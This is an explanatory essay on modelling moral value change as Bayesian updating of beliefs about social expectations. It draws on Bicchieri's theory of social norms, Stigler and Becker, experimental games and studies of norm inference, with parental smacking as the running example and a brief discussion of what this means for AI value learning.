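# Modelling moral value change as updating of beliefs about social expectations

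## What it means to explain a change of values by a change of beliefs

Moral views change, both within one person's life and between generations. People usually describe such a change by saying that values have changed. Economists, philosophers and researchers who study social norms have developed another description, in which people's deepest aims may stay the same while they change their beliefs about the facts and about what other people do and think is right. How much moral change fits this description matters to anyone who wants to end a harmful custom or build an AI system that learns what people value.

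A mother who smacked her first child and thought it right may now think that smacking a child is wrong. Such views can also shift greatly across a whole country. D'Souza, Imlach and colleagues (2026) found in *Declines in support for and use of corporal punishment of children* that almost 90% of New Zealand parents accepted physical punishment in certain circumstances in the 1980s and 1990s, but only 22% did by 2024/2025. The country made all such punishment illegal in 2007. These percentages describe different parents a generation apart, so part of the fall may come from younger parents who never held the old view.

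One way to explain the mother's change is that her ends changed. She used to care a lot about obedience and little about a child's fear and pain, and now it is the other way round.

In the alternative explanation, her ends stayed the same and only her beliefs changed. She always wanted her children to turn out well and to be a good parent in the eyes of people she respects. Some of the beliefs that changed are about the effects of smacking. She may once have thought that it teaches self-discipline, and now think that it does harm. In a July 2025 YouGov poll that included 749 parents in England, 73% of parents said that physical punishment damages a child's mental health, according to *Most parents believe physical punishment of children crosses the line*, a release from the NSPCC, a children's charity that campaigns for a ban.

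Her other beliefs are about other parents. In *Diagnosing Norms*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2016) describes a mother who hits her child hard because the parents around her do, and because she fears they will look down on her if she does not. That mother may dislike hitting. If she came to believe that her neighbours had stopped and would now be shocked by it, she would have good reason to stop too, and her ends would not need to change.

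### Beliefs, preferences and ends

A belief is a view about how things are. It can be true or false, and people hold it with more or less confidence. A preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another in a given situation. A person can prefer one thing but like the other more, as in Bicchieri's example of someone who loves chocolate ice cream but prefers vanilla because they are allergic to chocolate ice cream.

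A person values something terminally if she values it for its own sake, and instrumentally if she values it as a means to something else. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), make nearly the same distinction between fundamental and derived preferences. Suppose someone is offered a choice of two lottery tickets. She will not care which she gets until she learns that the left one has won, and then she will want it badly. Her preference between the tickets has changed, but she wanted a winning ticket all along.

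The line is harder to find in moral cases. Strohmaier and Messerli point out that one believer may obey God because she wants to do good and thinks that God commands what is good, while another does good because she wants to obey God. Both value obeying God and doing good, but they differ in which they value for its own sake. The mother could likewise want other parents' approval because she takes it as a sign that she is doing right, or want to do right because it brings approval, and we could not tell which from a list of what she values.

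Three attitudes need separate names, because one person can hold all of them at once and they can pull in different directions.

| Attitude | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical expectation | A belief about what other people in one's group actually do | "Most parents on my street smack their children." |
| Normative expectation | A belief about what other people think one ought to do | "Most parents on my street think that a good parent smacks." |
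| Personal norm | A person's own view of what ought to be done, whatever others think | "Parents ought not to smack." |

Here, a preference is conditional if a person prefers to follow a rule only when she has certain expectations about others. Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that enough people conditionally prefer to follow.

### Updating a belief while the ends stay fixed

Expectations change with evidence, and Bayes' rule is the standard account of how they should. For a hypothesis $H$ and an observation $E$,

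$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)+P(E\mid \neg H)\,P(\neg H)}$$

where $P(H)$ is a person's confidence in the hypothesis beforehand, and $P(E\mid H)$ and $P(E\mid\neg H)$ are the probabilities of the observation if the hypothesis is true and if it is false.

Let $H$ be the claim that most parents at the school think smacking is wrong, and suppose the mother gives it a probability of 0.2. She then sees one parent scold another for smacking while the bystanders nod. She judges that this would happen with probability 0.6 if $H$ is true and 0.15 if it is false. Her new probability for $H$ is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.12) = 0.5. A second, independent scene of the same kind raises it to 0.8.

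Suppose her preferences are fixed: ending a tantrum with a smack is worth 2 to her, smacking loses her 4 in regard if most parents think it wrong, and holding back reduces her payoff by 1 if they do not. If $p$ is her probability of $H$, smacking has an expected value of $2-4p$ and holding back has $-(1-p)$, so she smacks as long as $p$ is below 0.6. She smacks at 0.2 and 0.5, but stops at 0.8. An onlooker would see a sudden conversion, although her preferences have not changed.

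That calculation explains what she does, but not yet how she comes to think smacking is wrong, which is much harder to derive from beliefs about the neighbours.

Belief-based explanations can also allow more kinds of change than this one does. Bradley (2008), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, compares a model in which only new information changes an agent's preferences with one in which her prior beliefs may also change. Both keep her fundamental desires fixed, but Bradley's most general model lets those change too.

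It is also not enough to show that new information came before the change. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine an outgoing person who loses all taste for company after a letter brings news of a death. The news changed what she wants, without her concluding that parties are a poor means to some further end. Reading about a badly beaten child might change a mother's ends in the same way.

### The precedent in economics

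Stigler and Becker (1977) made the best-known attempt to explain changes in behaviour without changes in taste. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, they proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and much the same in everyone, and look for the causes of changed behaviour in prices and incomes. They granted that nobody could prove this directly, but argued that it would explain more than the alternative.

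In Stigler and Becker's model, households want underlying things, which Stigler and Becker call commodities, rather than market goods themselves. They produce these commodities from goods, time, skill and knowledge. Someone may therefore listen to more and more good music without having acquired a stronger taste for it. Practice has made her better at appreciating music, so an hour of listening yields more appreciation than it used to.

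Their treatment of advertising is closer to the mother's case, because advertising there works by changing beliefs. A household that buys a quantity $x$ of a product and sees an amount $A$ of advertising believes it gets $Z = g(A)\,x$ of what it really wants. The effective price of $Z$ is the product's price divided by $g$. An advertisement that doubles $g$ halves that price and so changes what people buy, whether or not the advertisement is true.

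If we replace $Z$ with a good name among other parents and $x$ with smacking, the mother's change has the same form. She used to think that smacking raised her standing and now thinks that it lowers it. Stigler and Becker did not make this substitution themselves. They discuss other people's approval mainly in connection with fashion, where they suppose that people want social distinction and get it by predicting what others will soon approve.

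The standard complaint is that explanations of this kind can be made to fit anything. Jacobs (2016) argues in *Accounting for Changing Tastes* that an economist can reconcile stable preferences with any sequence of choices after the fact, either by making the preferences complex enough or by supposing an unobserved change in circumstances when no observed one is found. Jacobs quotes Tyler Cowen, who saw no radical difference between saying that listening to music changes its power to relax and saying that listening changes the taste for it. But explaining behaviour by a change of values has the same weakness. Stigler and Becker called changes of taste "a convenient crutch to lean on when the analysis has bogged down", and "her values changed" will also fit whatever the mother does.

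Strohmaier and Messerli argue against explaining away every change of ends. The assumptions needed to keep tastes fixed can be as arbitrary as the changes of taste they replace, and some causes plausibly change a person's ends without involving her reasoning. They give heroin, growing up and pregnancy as examples, and the last has some bearing on how parents form their views. They still advise trying a stable-ends explanation before supposing a new end, which seems right.

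An explanation from expectations is easier to test than the 1977 model. Nobody can inspect the stock of "euphoric capital" with which Stigler and Becker explain heroin addiction, but a researcher can ask the mother what she thinks her neighbours do and approve of. The researcher can ask before her conduct changes, or give her accurate figures and see whether it changes. The explanation loses this advantage if the researcher infers her expectations from the conduct they are supposed to explain.

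### Three claims of different strength

The claim that expectations explain moral change can mean at least three things, and evidence for a weak version may not support a stronger one.

The weakest claim is the behavioural one, that changed expectations explain much change in morally relevant conduct. It would count against this claim if researchers corrected people's beliefs about others and conduct stayed the same, or if conduct changed widely while measured expectations did not. Some older findings support it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) cites a 1969 study by Warner and DeFleur, in which the main influence on discriminatory behaviour was what people believed society says one should do, not what they personally thought. But the mother in Bicchieri's example, who hits her child and may dislike doing it, also fits the behavioural claim, and she has no moral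 conviction in favour of hitting, so cases like hers cannot settle what moral values are.

The motive-plus-belief claim does concern values. It holds that apparent moral values consist of a stable motive to meet expectations plus beliefs about what others expect. On this view, when the mother sincerely says that smacking is wrong, she is expressing a lasting wish to be a parent others approve of, together with her current estimate of what they approve of. Her sincerity does not refute the claim. Bicchieri (2015), in *Why Do People Do What They Do?*, a training manual for UNICEF, notes that people easily believe they are following a moral rule when they are doing what others do. They tell themselves that they would never accept a bribe, and then accept one when everyone around them does.

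The belief-based account would face counterevidence if a person went on valuing something after she had stopped believing that anyone she cares about expects it, and when nobody would find out what she did. The rival account is internalisation, in which following a rule becomes an end in itself and no longer depends on outside reward or punishment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, if a person has fully internalised a rule, her expectations about whether others conform should have no effect on whether she does.

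Before anyone runs the test, defenders of the motive-plus-belief claim need to name the reference network, Bicchieri's term for the people whose conduct and opinions matter to a given choice. Otherwise they can always explain a lone dissenter by saying that she is living up to the expectations of her late grandmother, God, or readers not yet born. The claim would then fit anything, and the complaint against Stigler and Becker would apply again.

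The strongest claim is the identity claim, that valuing something morally is the same thing as believing that others expect it. One person who holds a personal norm while believing that others expect no such thing would refute it. Fleckman, Taylor and colleagues (2023) surveyed 3,049 US adults in late 2020 for *Levels of support for legislative bans to end physical punishment in schools and homes*. About 65% agreed that a federal law should ban physical punishment in public schools. Asked whether most US adults would support such a ban, 18% agreed and 59% disagreed. Because 65% and 59% add up to 124%, at least about a quarter of the sample must have backed the ban while denying that most other adults would. Backing a law is not quite the same as thinking a practice wrong, and "most US adults" may not be the people whose opinion these respondents care about. Even so, the identity claim looks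 very hard to defend. It would also make pluralistic ignorance impossible, in which most people privately reject a norm while believing that most others accept it.

### What depends on the answer

A value learner is an AI system that infers what people value from evidence, such as their choices and statements, and acts on the result. Indirect normativity means giving an AI system a procedure for finding out what to value, such as working out what people would want if they knew more, instead of a fixed list of values. Suppose a value learner had evidence only from the New Zealand parents of 1985. If only the behavioural claim is true, their conduct is poor evidence of their values, and the system would do better to ask them for their personal norms. If the motive-plus-belief claim is true, even their honest answers include an estimate of what their neighbours think, and a system that adopted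 "smacking is right" as a goal would keep acting on a belief that may have been false then and is certainly out of date now. If the identity claim is true, people have no values for the procedure to find apart from their beliefs about one another. If people hold some values that are expectation-independent, the procedure has to distinguish these from the rest, which people themselves often cannot do.

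## Social norms as conditional preferences

Bicchieri bases her theory of social norms, set out in *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006), on conditional preferences. An example is the preference of the mother who hits her child because other parents hit theirs and expect her to do the same. On Bicchieri's account, a norm consists only of the preferences and expectations of the people who maintain it, and it would cease to exist if they lost them.

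### The definition

Bicchieri starts with a rule of behaviour, a type of situation and a population. The rule is a social norm in that population if enough of its members satisfy two conditions:

1. Contingency: the person knows that the rule exists and applies to situations of this type.
2. Conditional preference: she prefers to conform to the rule in such situations, provided that
   - (a) she believes that enough people in the population conform to it, and either
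   - (b) she believes that enough people expect her to conform, or
   - (b′) she believes that enough people expect her to conform, prefer that she does, and may punish or reward her.

The belief in (a) is an empirical expectation, and those in (b) and (b′) are normative expectations, where "expect" has a moral sense because it concerns an obligation. Most people would agree that a driver ought to keep to the same side of the road as everyone else, but that "ought" may only be advice about safety, not a claim about obligation.

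The normative condition has two versions because people differ in why they conform. Some divide a cake fairly without any threat because they accept that others are entitled to expect it. Others do so only if someone might blame or praise them. People also differ in how many conformers they count as "enough", and each person conforms if she believes that the number has passed her own threshold.

The 2006 definition also requires a mixed-motive situation, in which people's interests partly conflict but everyone can gain from joint restraint. Rules about sharing, returning favours and keeping promises fit this well, but it is less clear that smacking a child does. *Nudging with Care* (Bicchieri and Dimant, 2019) drops this requirement and replaces the population with the person's reference network, so its definition can cover the mother who smacks her child.

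Bicchieri offers the definition as a rational reconstruction. She thinks that people often follow norms automatically, without working through these conditions in their heads. Someone who always tells the truth may never have wondered whether he would still do so among habitual liars. But by definition, anyone who follows a social norm would no longer want to follow it if she came to believe that others did not follow it or did not expect her to.

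### Norms that exist but that people do not follow

A rule can meet this definition even when hardly anyone acts on it. Bicchieri uses the term "conditional followers" for people who satisfy both conditions. They become actual followers only if they also believe that enough others conform and that enough others expect them to conform. A norm exists in a population if enough people are conditional followers, and the population follows it if enough of those people are also actual followers.

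Bicchieri and Dimant illustrate this with two communities in which people believe that others disapprove of bribery. In one, bribes are rare, and people refuse to pay them. In the other, everyone sees others paying bribes, so people who would have refused in the first community pay too. Both communities have a norm against bribery, but the second may not follow it.

People can also avoid a norm without breaking it. *The Rules We Live By* cites Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers. The Ik mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and be owed a favour, and they hunted alone and in secret to avoid sharing. Their norms of reciprocity explain this behaviour, although an observer would rarely have seen them reciprocate.

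A population's behaviour can therefore change greatly while its conditional preferences stay the same. Some of the New Zealand parents who smacked their children in 1985 may already have been willing to stop if other parents stopped. We cannot tell from the survey figures on approval, because they measure personal norms, not what parents would have done if their expectations had been different.

### How a norm transforms the prisoner's dilemma

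Bicchieri uses the prisoner's dilemma to show how a norm affects a choice. Two people decide separately whether to cooperate or defect. In her example, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Someone who cares only about these payoffs will defect, since 4 is better than 2 if the other person cooperates and 1 is better than 0 if the other person defects. Two such people get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

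Other people would rank the four outcomes differently. Bicchieri compares the narrowly self-interested player with a norm follower whose expectations are met, a benevolent player who also cares about the other's welfare, and a pure altruist who believes the other player is selfish.

| Outcome | Self-interested | Norm follower | Benevolent | Altruist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2nd | Best | Best | 2nd |
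| Both defect | 3rd | 2nd | 2nd | 3rd |
| She defects, the other cooperates | Best | 3rd | Worst | Worst |
| She cooperates, the other defects | Worst | Worst | 3rd | Best |

A norm follower prefers to cooperate if she expects the other player to cooperate, and to defect if she expects the other player to defect. When both players have these preferences, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are each a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player would do better by changing her choice alone. They now face a coordination game, and what they do depends on what they believe about each other. But a self-interested player still faces the prisoner's dilemma, and a norm follower may not know which kind of partner she has.

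The norm follower and the benevolent player are hard to tell apart, because both cooperate with someone they expect to cooperate. Bicchieri suggests an experiment to distinguish them. The experimenter selects people who cooperate when they expect cooperation, and tells each of them that the other player will choose next and must make the opposite choice. Each participant must then either exploit the other player or be exploited. A benevolent person should accept being exploited if the loss is not too great, whereas someone who was only following a norm would see no reason to. The same method could help to distinguish concern for a child from concern for what the neighbours expect.

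### The norm-based utility function

In the appendix to the chapter, Bicchieri turns this into a utility function. Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*, restate it as

$$U_i(s)=\pi_i(s)-k_i\max_{s_{-j}\in L_{-j}}\;\max_{m\neq j}\{\pi_m(N_j(s_{-j}),s_{-j})-\pi_m(s),\,0\}$$

Here $s$ is the players' combination of strategies, and $\pi_i(s)$ is player $i$'s material payoff from it. Player $j$ breaks the norm, and $N_j(s_{-j})$ is what the norm requires $j$ to do, given the others' strategies. $L_{-j}$ is the set of strategies by the others for which the norm requires anything of $j$. The number $k_i\geq 0$ is player $i$'s sensitivity to the norm. In words, we take the largest loss that the violation causes to anyone except the violator, multiply it by $k_i$, and subtract the result from $i$'s payoff.

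Suppose the norm tells each player to cooperate if the other does. Nobody breaks it when both cooperate, and it gives no instruction to someone whose partner defects, so the payoffs of 2 and 1 for mutual cooperation and mutual defection stay as they were. If one player defects on a cooperator, the victim gets 0 instead of 2, which is a loss of 2. Writing $C$ for cooperate and $D$ for defect, with the player's own move first, we get

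$$U(C,C)=2,\quad U(D,D)=1,\quad U(D,C)=4-2k,\quad U(C,D)=-2k$$

With $k=2$, exploiting a cooperator is worth 0 and being exploited is worth −4. The function lowers both payoffs because, for Bicchieri, a person sensitive to a norm dislikes both violating it and being the victim of a violation.

Cooperating with a cooperator is the better choice when $4-2k < 2$, that is, when $k > 1$. The norm follower's full ranking requires $k > 1.5$, because mutual defection is better than exploiting a cooperator only above that value. A player with $k=1.2$ would still cooperate with someone she expected to cooperate.

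The function also tells us how confident a norm follower has to be before she cooperates. If $p$ is the probability that her partner will cooperate, cooperating is worth $2p-2k(1-p)$ to her and defecting is worth $(4-2k)p+(1-p)$. For $k$ above 1, she should cooperate if

$$p>\frac{2k+1}{4k-1}$$

With $k=2$ the threshold is 5/7, or about 0.71. Bicchieri's appendix gives it as one half, but with her payoffs the threshold only approaches one half as $k$ becomes very large.

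A player with $k=2$ who puts $p$ at 0.75 will therefore cooperate. If a few defections lower her estimate to 0.65, she will defect, even though her payoffs and her sensitivity to the norm have not changed. Bicchieri thinks something like this happens in experiments where people play such games repeatedly. Cooperation starts high and falls steeply once some players defect.

The 2006 function has no term for what a player thinks others expect of her. It takes the norm as given, and her beliefs enter only through $p$. Bicchieri and Sontuoso describe their own later version, which adds a switch that is 1 if the player believes that everyone else will follow some rule and 0 if she does not. When the switch is 0, only her material payoff is left. This is close to an explanation in which ends stay fixed and beliefs change, with $k$ as the fixed part. But $k$ does not distinguish between motives,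 so a mother who fears gossip and a mother who thinks her neighbours' expectations are fair could have the same $k$.

### Fashions, conventions and moral rules

People use the word "norm" for several other regularities. Bicchieri distinguishes them by whether people's preferences depend on their expectations and, if so, on which ones.

| Kind of behaviour | What the preference to conform depends on | Example |
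|---|---|---|
| Custom | The person's own needs | Wearing a coat in a Pittsburgh winter |
| Descriptive norm | What others do | Wearing a miniskirt in the 1960s |
| Convention | What others do, where everyone gains by matching | Hand signals on a trading floor |
| Social norm | What others do and what they think one ought to do | Returning a favour |
| Moral rule | The person's own view of what is right | Not killing someone one dislikes |

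Bicchieri treats a convention as a special kind of descriptive norm, in which everyone wants to match everyone else. The fashion for miniskirts was not a convention in this sense, because the women who copied the first ones wanted to match the trendsetters, who did not care whether anyone copied them. The signals used on a trading floor are a convention, because a trader who makes up her own cannot buy or sell. She is the one who loses out, and nobody thinks she has done something immoral. Social norms are different because people can often gain by breaking them. Someone who expects everyone else to share has a selfish reason to keep everything, so this empirical expectation will not usually be enough to make her share.

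A rule can move from one row of the table to another. Driving on the right begins as a convention, but people blame a reckless driver for endangering others. Footbinding in China may have started with a dancer at court, and it spread until families that refused to bind their daughters' feet faced ostracism and could not find them husbands. The same rule can also be of different kinds for different people, because its kind depends on each person's attitude to it.

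Expectations are crucial in sustaining social norms but not necessarily moral rules. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, illustrates the difference with excuses. "Nobody else pays" is a reasonable excuse for not paying one's dues, but few people would accept a similar excuse from a soldier who joined his comrades in killing prisoners. In 2006, however, Bicchieri questioned whether moral rules are really unconditional, doubting that people would keep to even their most valued principles in a community where murder was routine.

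This distinction classes much of ordinary morality as social norms. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that our moral obligation to be just depends on expecting others to be just too. Bicchieri replies that Hume's rules of justice are therefore social norms, and she says the same of fairness, reciprocity and cooperation with strangers. Many people would call these their values. But her taxonomy does not show that such values depend on expectations, because unconditional commitment is part of her definition of a moral rule. If someone would share equally even among people who never share, equal sharing is by her definition not a social norm for that person. Experiments are needed to find out how many people are like that.

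### When the two expectations conflict

Bicchieri and Erte Xiao tested the two kinds of expectation against each other in *Do the Right Thing* (2008). They used the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money with another who has no say. Some dictators learned either that most players in an earlier session had been generous or that most had been selfish. Others learned either that most earlier players thought one should be generous or that most thought one should be selfish. Further groups received both kinds of message, which could agree or conflict.

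When the messages did not conflict, both kinds influenced what dictators expected and how much they gave. When one message pointed to generosity and the other to selfishness, only the message about what people had done affected the dictators' choices. Bicchieri and Xiao also found that, in these conflict cases, a dictator's belief about what others would do predicted her own choice, while her belief about what others thought right had no significant effect once they controlled for the first belief.

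The definition predicts part of this. A conditional follower needs both expectations, so someone who learns that most people are selfish should feel free to be selfish, no matter how many of them praise generosity. But the definition also requires beliefs about what others think is right, which is harder to reconcile with the finding that those beliefs had no independent effect. On these results alone, giving in the dictator game looks more like a descriptive norm than a social one.

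The game itself may be part of the explanation. When Bicchieri surveyed people at Carnegie Mellon University about the right division of 10, the answers clustered at keeping everything and splitting equally. *Words or deeds*, a later paper by Xiao and Bicchieri, reports an experiment that let dictators choose whether to find out what others had done or what others thought right. Most of them looked when it was free, choosing the two kinds of information equally often, but more than 80% would not pay even a very small cost for either. In an online discussion of the experiment, where she also mentioned the survey, Bicchieri said she suspected that they avoided paying because it would feel like a commitment to act on what they learned. The anthropologist Dan Sperber offered another explanation in the same discussion, that they saw no shared norm in the game and felt free to do as they liked.

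Bicchieri and Sontuoso describe an experiment by Bicchieri and Chavez (2010) in which normative expectations had a clearer influence. It used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money and a responder can reject the division, leaving both with nothing. Proposers could split $10 equally, keep $8 and offer $2, or let a coin decide between these two divisions. Most players thought that others would consider both the equal split and the coin fair. Proposers used the coin most often when responders could see that they had used it. When responders did not know that the coin was available, proposers chose the equal split much more often than the coin. When responders knew about the coin but could not tell whether it had produced the offer, the most common choice was to keep $8.

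So proposers considered what responders would think fair, and many evaded the norm as soon as they could do so undetected. They seem to fit condition (b′), which describes people who conform when others might punish them. This is good evidence for the behavioural claim that expectations explain much of what people do, but weak evidence about what the proposers valued.

### Personal norms and two kinds of critic

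The philosopher Shaun Nichols accepted that norms explain behaviour in these games, but argued in *Emotions, norms, and the genealogy of fairness* (2010) that at least some people want to follow a norm of equal division even when they do not expect others to. For those people, equal division would be a personal norm, and correcting their beliefs about others should not stop them from sharing.

Bicchieri (2010) replied to Nichols and other critics in *Norms, preferences, and conditional behavior* and discussed how social and personal norms are related. A year later, in the discussion of *Words or deeds*, she held that moral and social norms lie on a continuum. She did not deny that personal norms can also be conditional, though only in certain circumstances, but she still thought the difference between conditional and unconditional preferences matters.

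This seems an adequate defence of her theory of social norms, since the definition never required everybody to be a conditional follower. It helps less with extending the theory to moral values in general. If one person follows a rule of fairness conditionally and another follows the same rule unconditionally, the motive-plus-belief claim may be true of the first person but not the second.

Nicolas Baumard raised a different difficulty in the same discussion. When Antanas Mockus was mayor of Bogotá, television showed the city's total water consumption, and enough people cut their use for the saving to last. They seem to have cut back on condition that others did. But Baumard pointed out that it is hard to see why anyone should save water if nobody else in Bogotá is doing so. A person with a constant sense of fairness would still need to know what others were doing to tell what was fair. If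 that is right, her conduct can depend on what others do even though the value behind it does not, so the conditional preferences in Bicchieri's definition do not show that a person lacks terminal values.

In *Explaining Norms* (2013), Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood reject Bicchieri's starting point and argue that norms are clusters of normative attitudes. A group has a norm if a significant proportion of its members hold the relevant attitude, for instance that one must not smack children, and a significant proportion know that others hold it. A norm can therefore exist without conditional preferences or a matching practice. Moral norms count as norms on this account. A norm is social if people's judgements rest partly on an existing practice.

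The two accounts disagree about a street where every parent privately thinks smacking is wrong but smacks because she believes the other parents do it and approve of it. Bicchieri would say that the street has a social norm of smacking and that the parents follow it. Brennan and his co-authors would say there is no such norm, because none of the parents approves of smacking. The accounts also disagree about a street where all the parents think smacking is wrong, know that they agree, and would each refrain whatever the others did. Brennan and his co-authors would call this a norm, while Bicchieri would call it a moral rule that the parents happen to share.

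Bicchieri's account is the better guide to behaviour. She reports in her 2014 chapter that many studies find no correlation between people's personal normative beliefs and what they do, even for honesty, which people learn early. Their behaviour is more reliably related to what they believe their group thinks is right. But explaining why people come to think smacking is wrong requires explaining the attitudes in Brennan and his co-authors' definition, which Bicchieri's conditions do not include.

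### Measuring conditionality

What people expect of others does not by itself show that their conduct depends on it. In a study from the early 1970s that Bicchieri cites in *The Rules We Live By*, every landlord interviewed in Oregon said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. If their willingness had depended on expecting most others to do the same, many should have hesitated.

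Mistakes about why people follow a practice can waste years of work. Bicchieri and Dimant discuss the many failed attempts to end child marriage. An observer would see girls marrying young whatever the parents' reasons, but different reasons call for different campaigns. If the practice is a social norm, a campaign has to change what parents believe about both the conduct and the opinions of others. If it is only a descriptive norm, changing their beliefs about conduct may be enough. News that other families are waiting will not sway parents who see early marriage as a moral duty. Nor will it sway parents who marry their daughters young because they think an unmarried girl is in danger of rape, since that is a belief about the world and not about other parents' views.

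The researcher also has to find out whose conduct and opinions matter. When Bicchieri and her colleagues studied sanitation in India, they were surprised to find that people's reference network for sanitation decisions included family and close friends but not neighbours. A researcher who only told people what their neighbours did would have seen little effect, and might have concluded that the behaviour was unconditional.

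Asking people for their reasons does not settle whether their preferences depend on other people. In Bibb Latané and John Darley's experiments on emergencies, people were less likely to help someone in distress the more bystanders there were, but were unaware that the bystanders affected them. Other people who read a description of the experiments also predicted that the bystanders would make no difference. A parent who says she would never smack her child, whatever anyone else did, may be just as wrong about herself.

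It is better to change the expectation and see whether behaviour changes, as Bicchieri and Xiao did with their messages to dictators. This is often impossible in the field, so researchers have to ask people what they would do if others behaved or thought differently. Bicchieri and Dimant note that many Muslim women wear a veil proudly as a sign of religious identity, while some women in strict Muslim countries wear it only because they could be severely punished for going without. Two such women on the same street might give the same answers about how many women there wear a veil and how many people think they should. Their answers would differ only when a researcher asked what each would do if the others stopped and nobody minded.

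## How people infer a norm from what others do

A mother who moves to a new street has to find out what the parents there do and what they think is right before she can conform. Few of them will tell her, but she may see a father smack his son outside a shop and notice whether any other parent frowns. Bicchieri's theory explains how she will act once she has formed her expectations, but not how she forms them from such evidence. Psychologists and computer scientists have modelled this step as Bayesian inference about a hidden cause.

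### A hidden cause that many people share

Suppose a visitor to a foreign cafeteria sees a diner carry her tray across the room to a rack. The diner may like tidy tables, or there may be a norm of returning trays. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, propose that people treat a norm as a constraint that everyone in a setting shares, whereas desires differ from person to person. The visitor can therefore combine evidence from all the diners to infer the norm, but has to infer each diner's desires separately.

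Suppose the visitor starts with a probability of 0.5 that the cafeteria has this norm. She thinks a diner will return her tray with probability 0.7 if the norm exists and 0.3 if it does not, since some people like to tidy up anyway. One returned tray raises her confidence to 0.7, and five in a row raise it to almost 0.99. The second figure assumes that the diners decide independently. If the last four were only copying the first, seeing them should hardly have raised her confidence above 0.7.

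Now suppose that the first diner she sees leaves without returning her tray. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(N\mid \text{left})=\frac{0.3\times 0.5}{0.3\times 0.5+0.7\times 0.5}=0.3$$

A bystander then asks the diner to come back and return it. The visitor thinks a bystander would do this with probability 0.4 if the norm exists, but only 0.05 if it does not, because people rarely rebuke strangers over something no rule covers. Her confidence becomes

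$$P(N\mid \text{left, objection})=\frac{0.4\times 0.3}{0.4\times 0.3+0.05\times 0.7}\approx 0.77$$

She is now more confident that the norm exists than when she walked in, even though the only diner she has watched broke it. If the bystander had seen everything and kept quiet, her confidence would have fallen further, to 0.21.

Disapproval can also inform people who did not see the behaviour. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tells a friend that the prime minister has behaved inappropriately. The prime minister never hears the remark, so it is not a punishment, but it may change the friend's idea of how prime ministers should behave.

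An objection is weaker evidence of a norm when the objector has another reason to object. If the bystander owns the cafeteria and would otherwise have to clear the tray himself, the visitor might expect him to object with probability 0.3 even without a norm. His objection would then raise her confidence only from 0.30 to 0.36. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, found that people take such motives into account. In their first experiment, 358 participants read about invented societies in which an authority could punish an unfamiliar act, such as "daxing", harshly, mildly or not at all. Participants who knew that the authority cared about justice thought the act more wrong if it was punished. The effect was a little over half as large when the authority did not particularly care about justice, and smaller still when participants already believed that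 the act was harmless. In that last case, they tended to conclude that the authority was biased. A parent who is sure that smacking does no harm may likewise take a neighbour's scolding as evidence that the neighbour is biased.

### Whether norms work through desires

Tan and Ong tested their account on 200 US participants with two illustrated stories. In one, Bailey finishes a restaurant meal and can return the tray or leave it. Participants then learn that Bailey left it, and that Casey, who was watching unnoticed, can ask Bailey to return it or say nothing. In the other story, which has the same structure, a pedestrian can drop crumpled paper on the street.

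For each story, some participants estimated how likely the norm was to begin with, what the characters probably wanted, and how they would act with or without the norm. Tan and Ong put these estimates into several causal models, calculated what a Bayesian would conclude from each action, and compared the results with the conclusions of another group of about 50 people. The models differ in how a norm affects behavior. The last two columns give the correlation between each model's results and people's conclusions.

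| Model | How a norm affects conduct | Trays | Littering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Directly, and by changing desires | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | Directly, while desires stay independent of it | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | Only by changing desires | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | The model contains no norm | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norm only | Directly, and the model contains no desires | 0.384 | 0.461 |

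People's judgements moved in the same directions as in the cafeteria calculation. They thought the norm less likely after seeing someone break it, and more likely again after someone objected. It is less clear which model they had in mind, because the fully connected model did best on littering but, on trays, did worse than both of its main rivals and no better than a model with no norm.

Tan and Ong still prefer the fully connected model because it has the highest average correlation over the two stories, although its 0.939 is barely above the joint-effect model's 0.931. They also point to the estimates that went into the models. Participants thought Bailey was more likely to want to return the tray if the norm existed, which the joint-effect model rules out. They also thought the norm would make returning the tray more likely whatever Bailey wanted, which the desire-mediation model rules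 out. This seems better evidence than the correlations, since a model can correlate well with people's judgements and still be systematically wrong. For example, the desire-mediation model had a correlation of 0.828 even though it greatly overestimated how likely people would think the norm was after someone littered. Tan and Ong suspect that the tray result is unclear because different participants had different intuitive theories. Many were also certain of the norm before anyone had acted, which made it hard to detect any rise in confidence when someone complied.

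Duan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian perspective on observers' inference of group norms*, avoided familiar norms by using groups of cartoon figures that moved across a screen either in a straight line or by jumping. Each of their three experiments had 32 participants. In the third, participants' average confidence in a norm of moving straight was 0.32 when a quarter of the figures did so, 0.57 when half did, 0.75 when three quarters did and 0.85 when all did. This time the best model was the one with independent norms and desires, followed by the fully connected model. Participants had no time to internalise a norm about how the figures move, whereas Duan and colleagues suggest that people have internalised familiar norms, such as the one against littering, and so assume that others want to comply with them.

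Duan and colleagues intended these participants to infer what the figures ought to do, but it is less clear that they did. None of the figures objected when another jumped, and jumping did no harm. The participants may have used "norm" to mean only what the group usually did. If so, they had formed an empirical expectation without a normative one.

Both studies also concern people's intuitive theories of norms, which may be wrong. Tan and Ong say they are not trying to show how norms really relate to desires, and they leave open the possibility that shared expectations explain norms. Their participants believed that norms change what people want, but this is only weak evidence that people internalise norms.

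### Learning many rules at once

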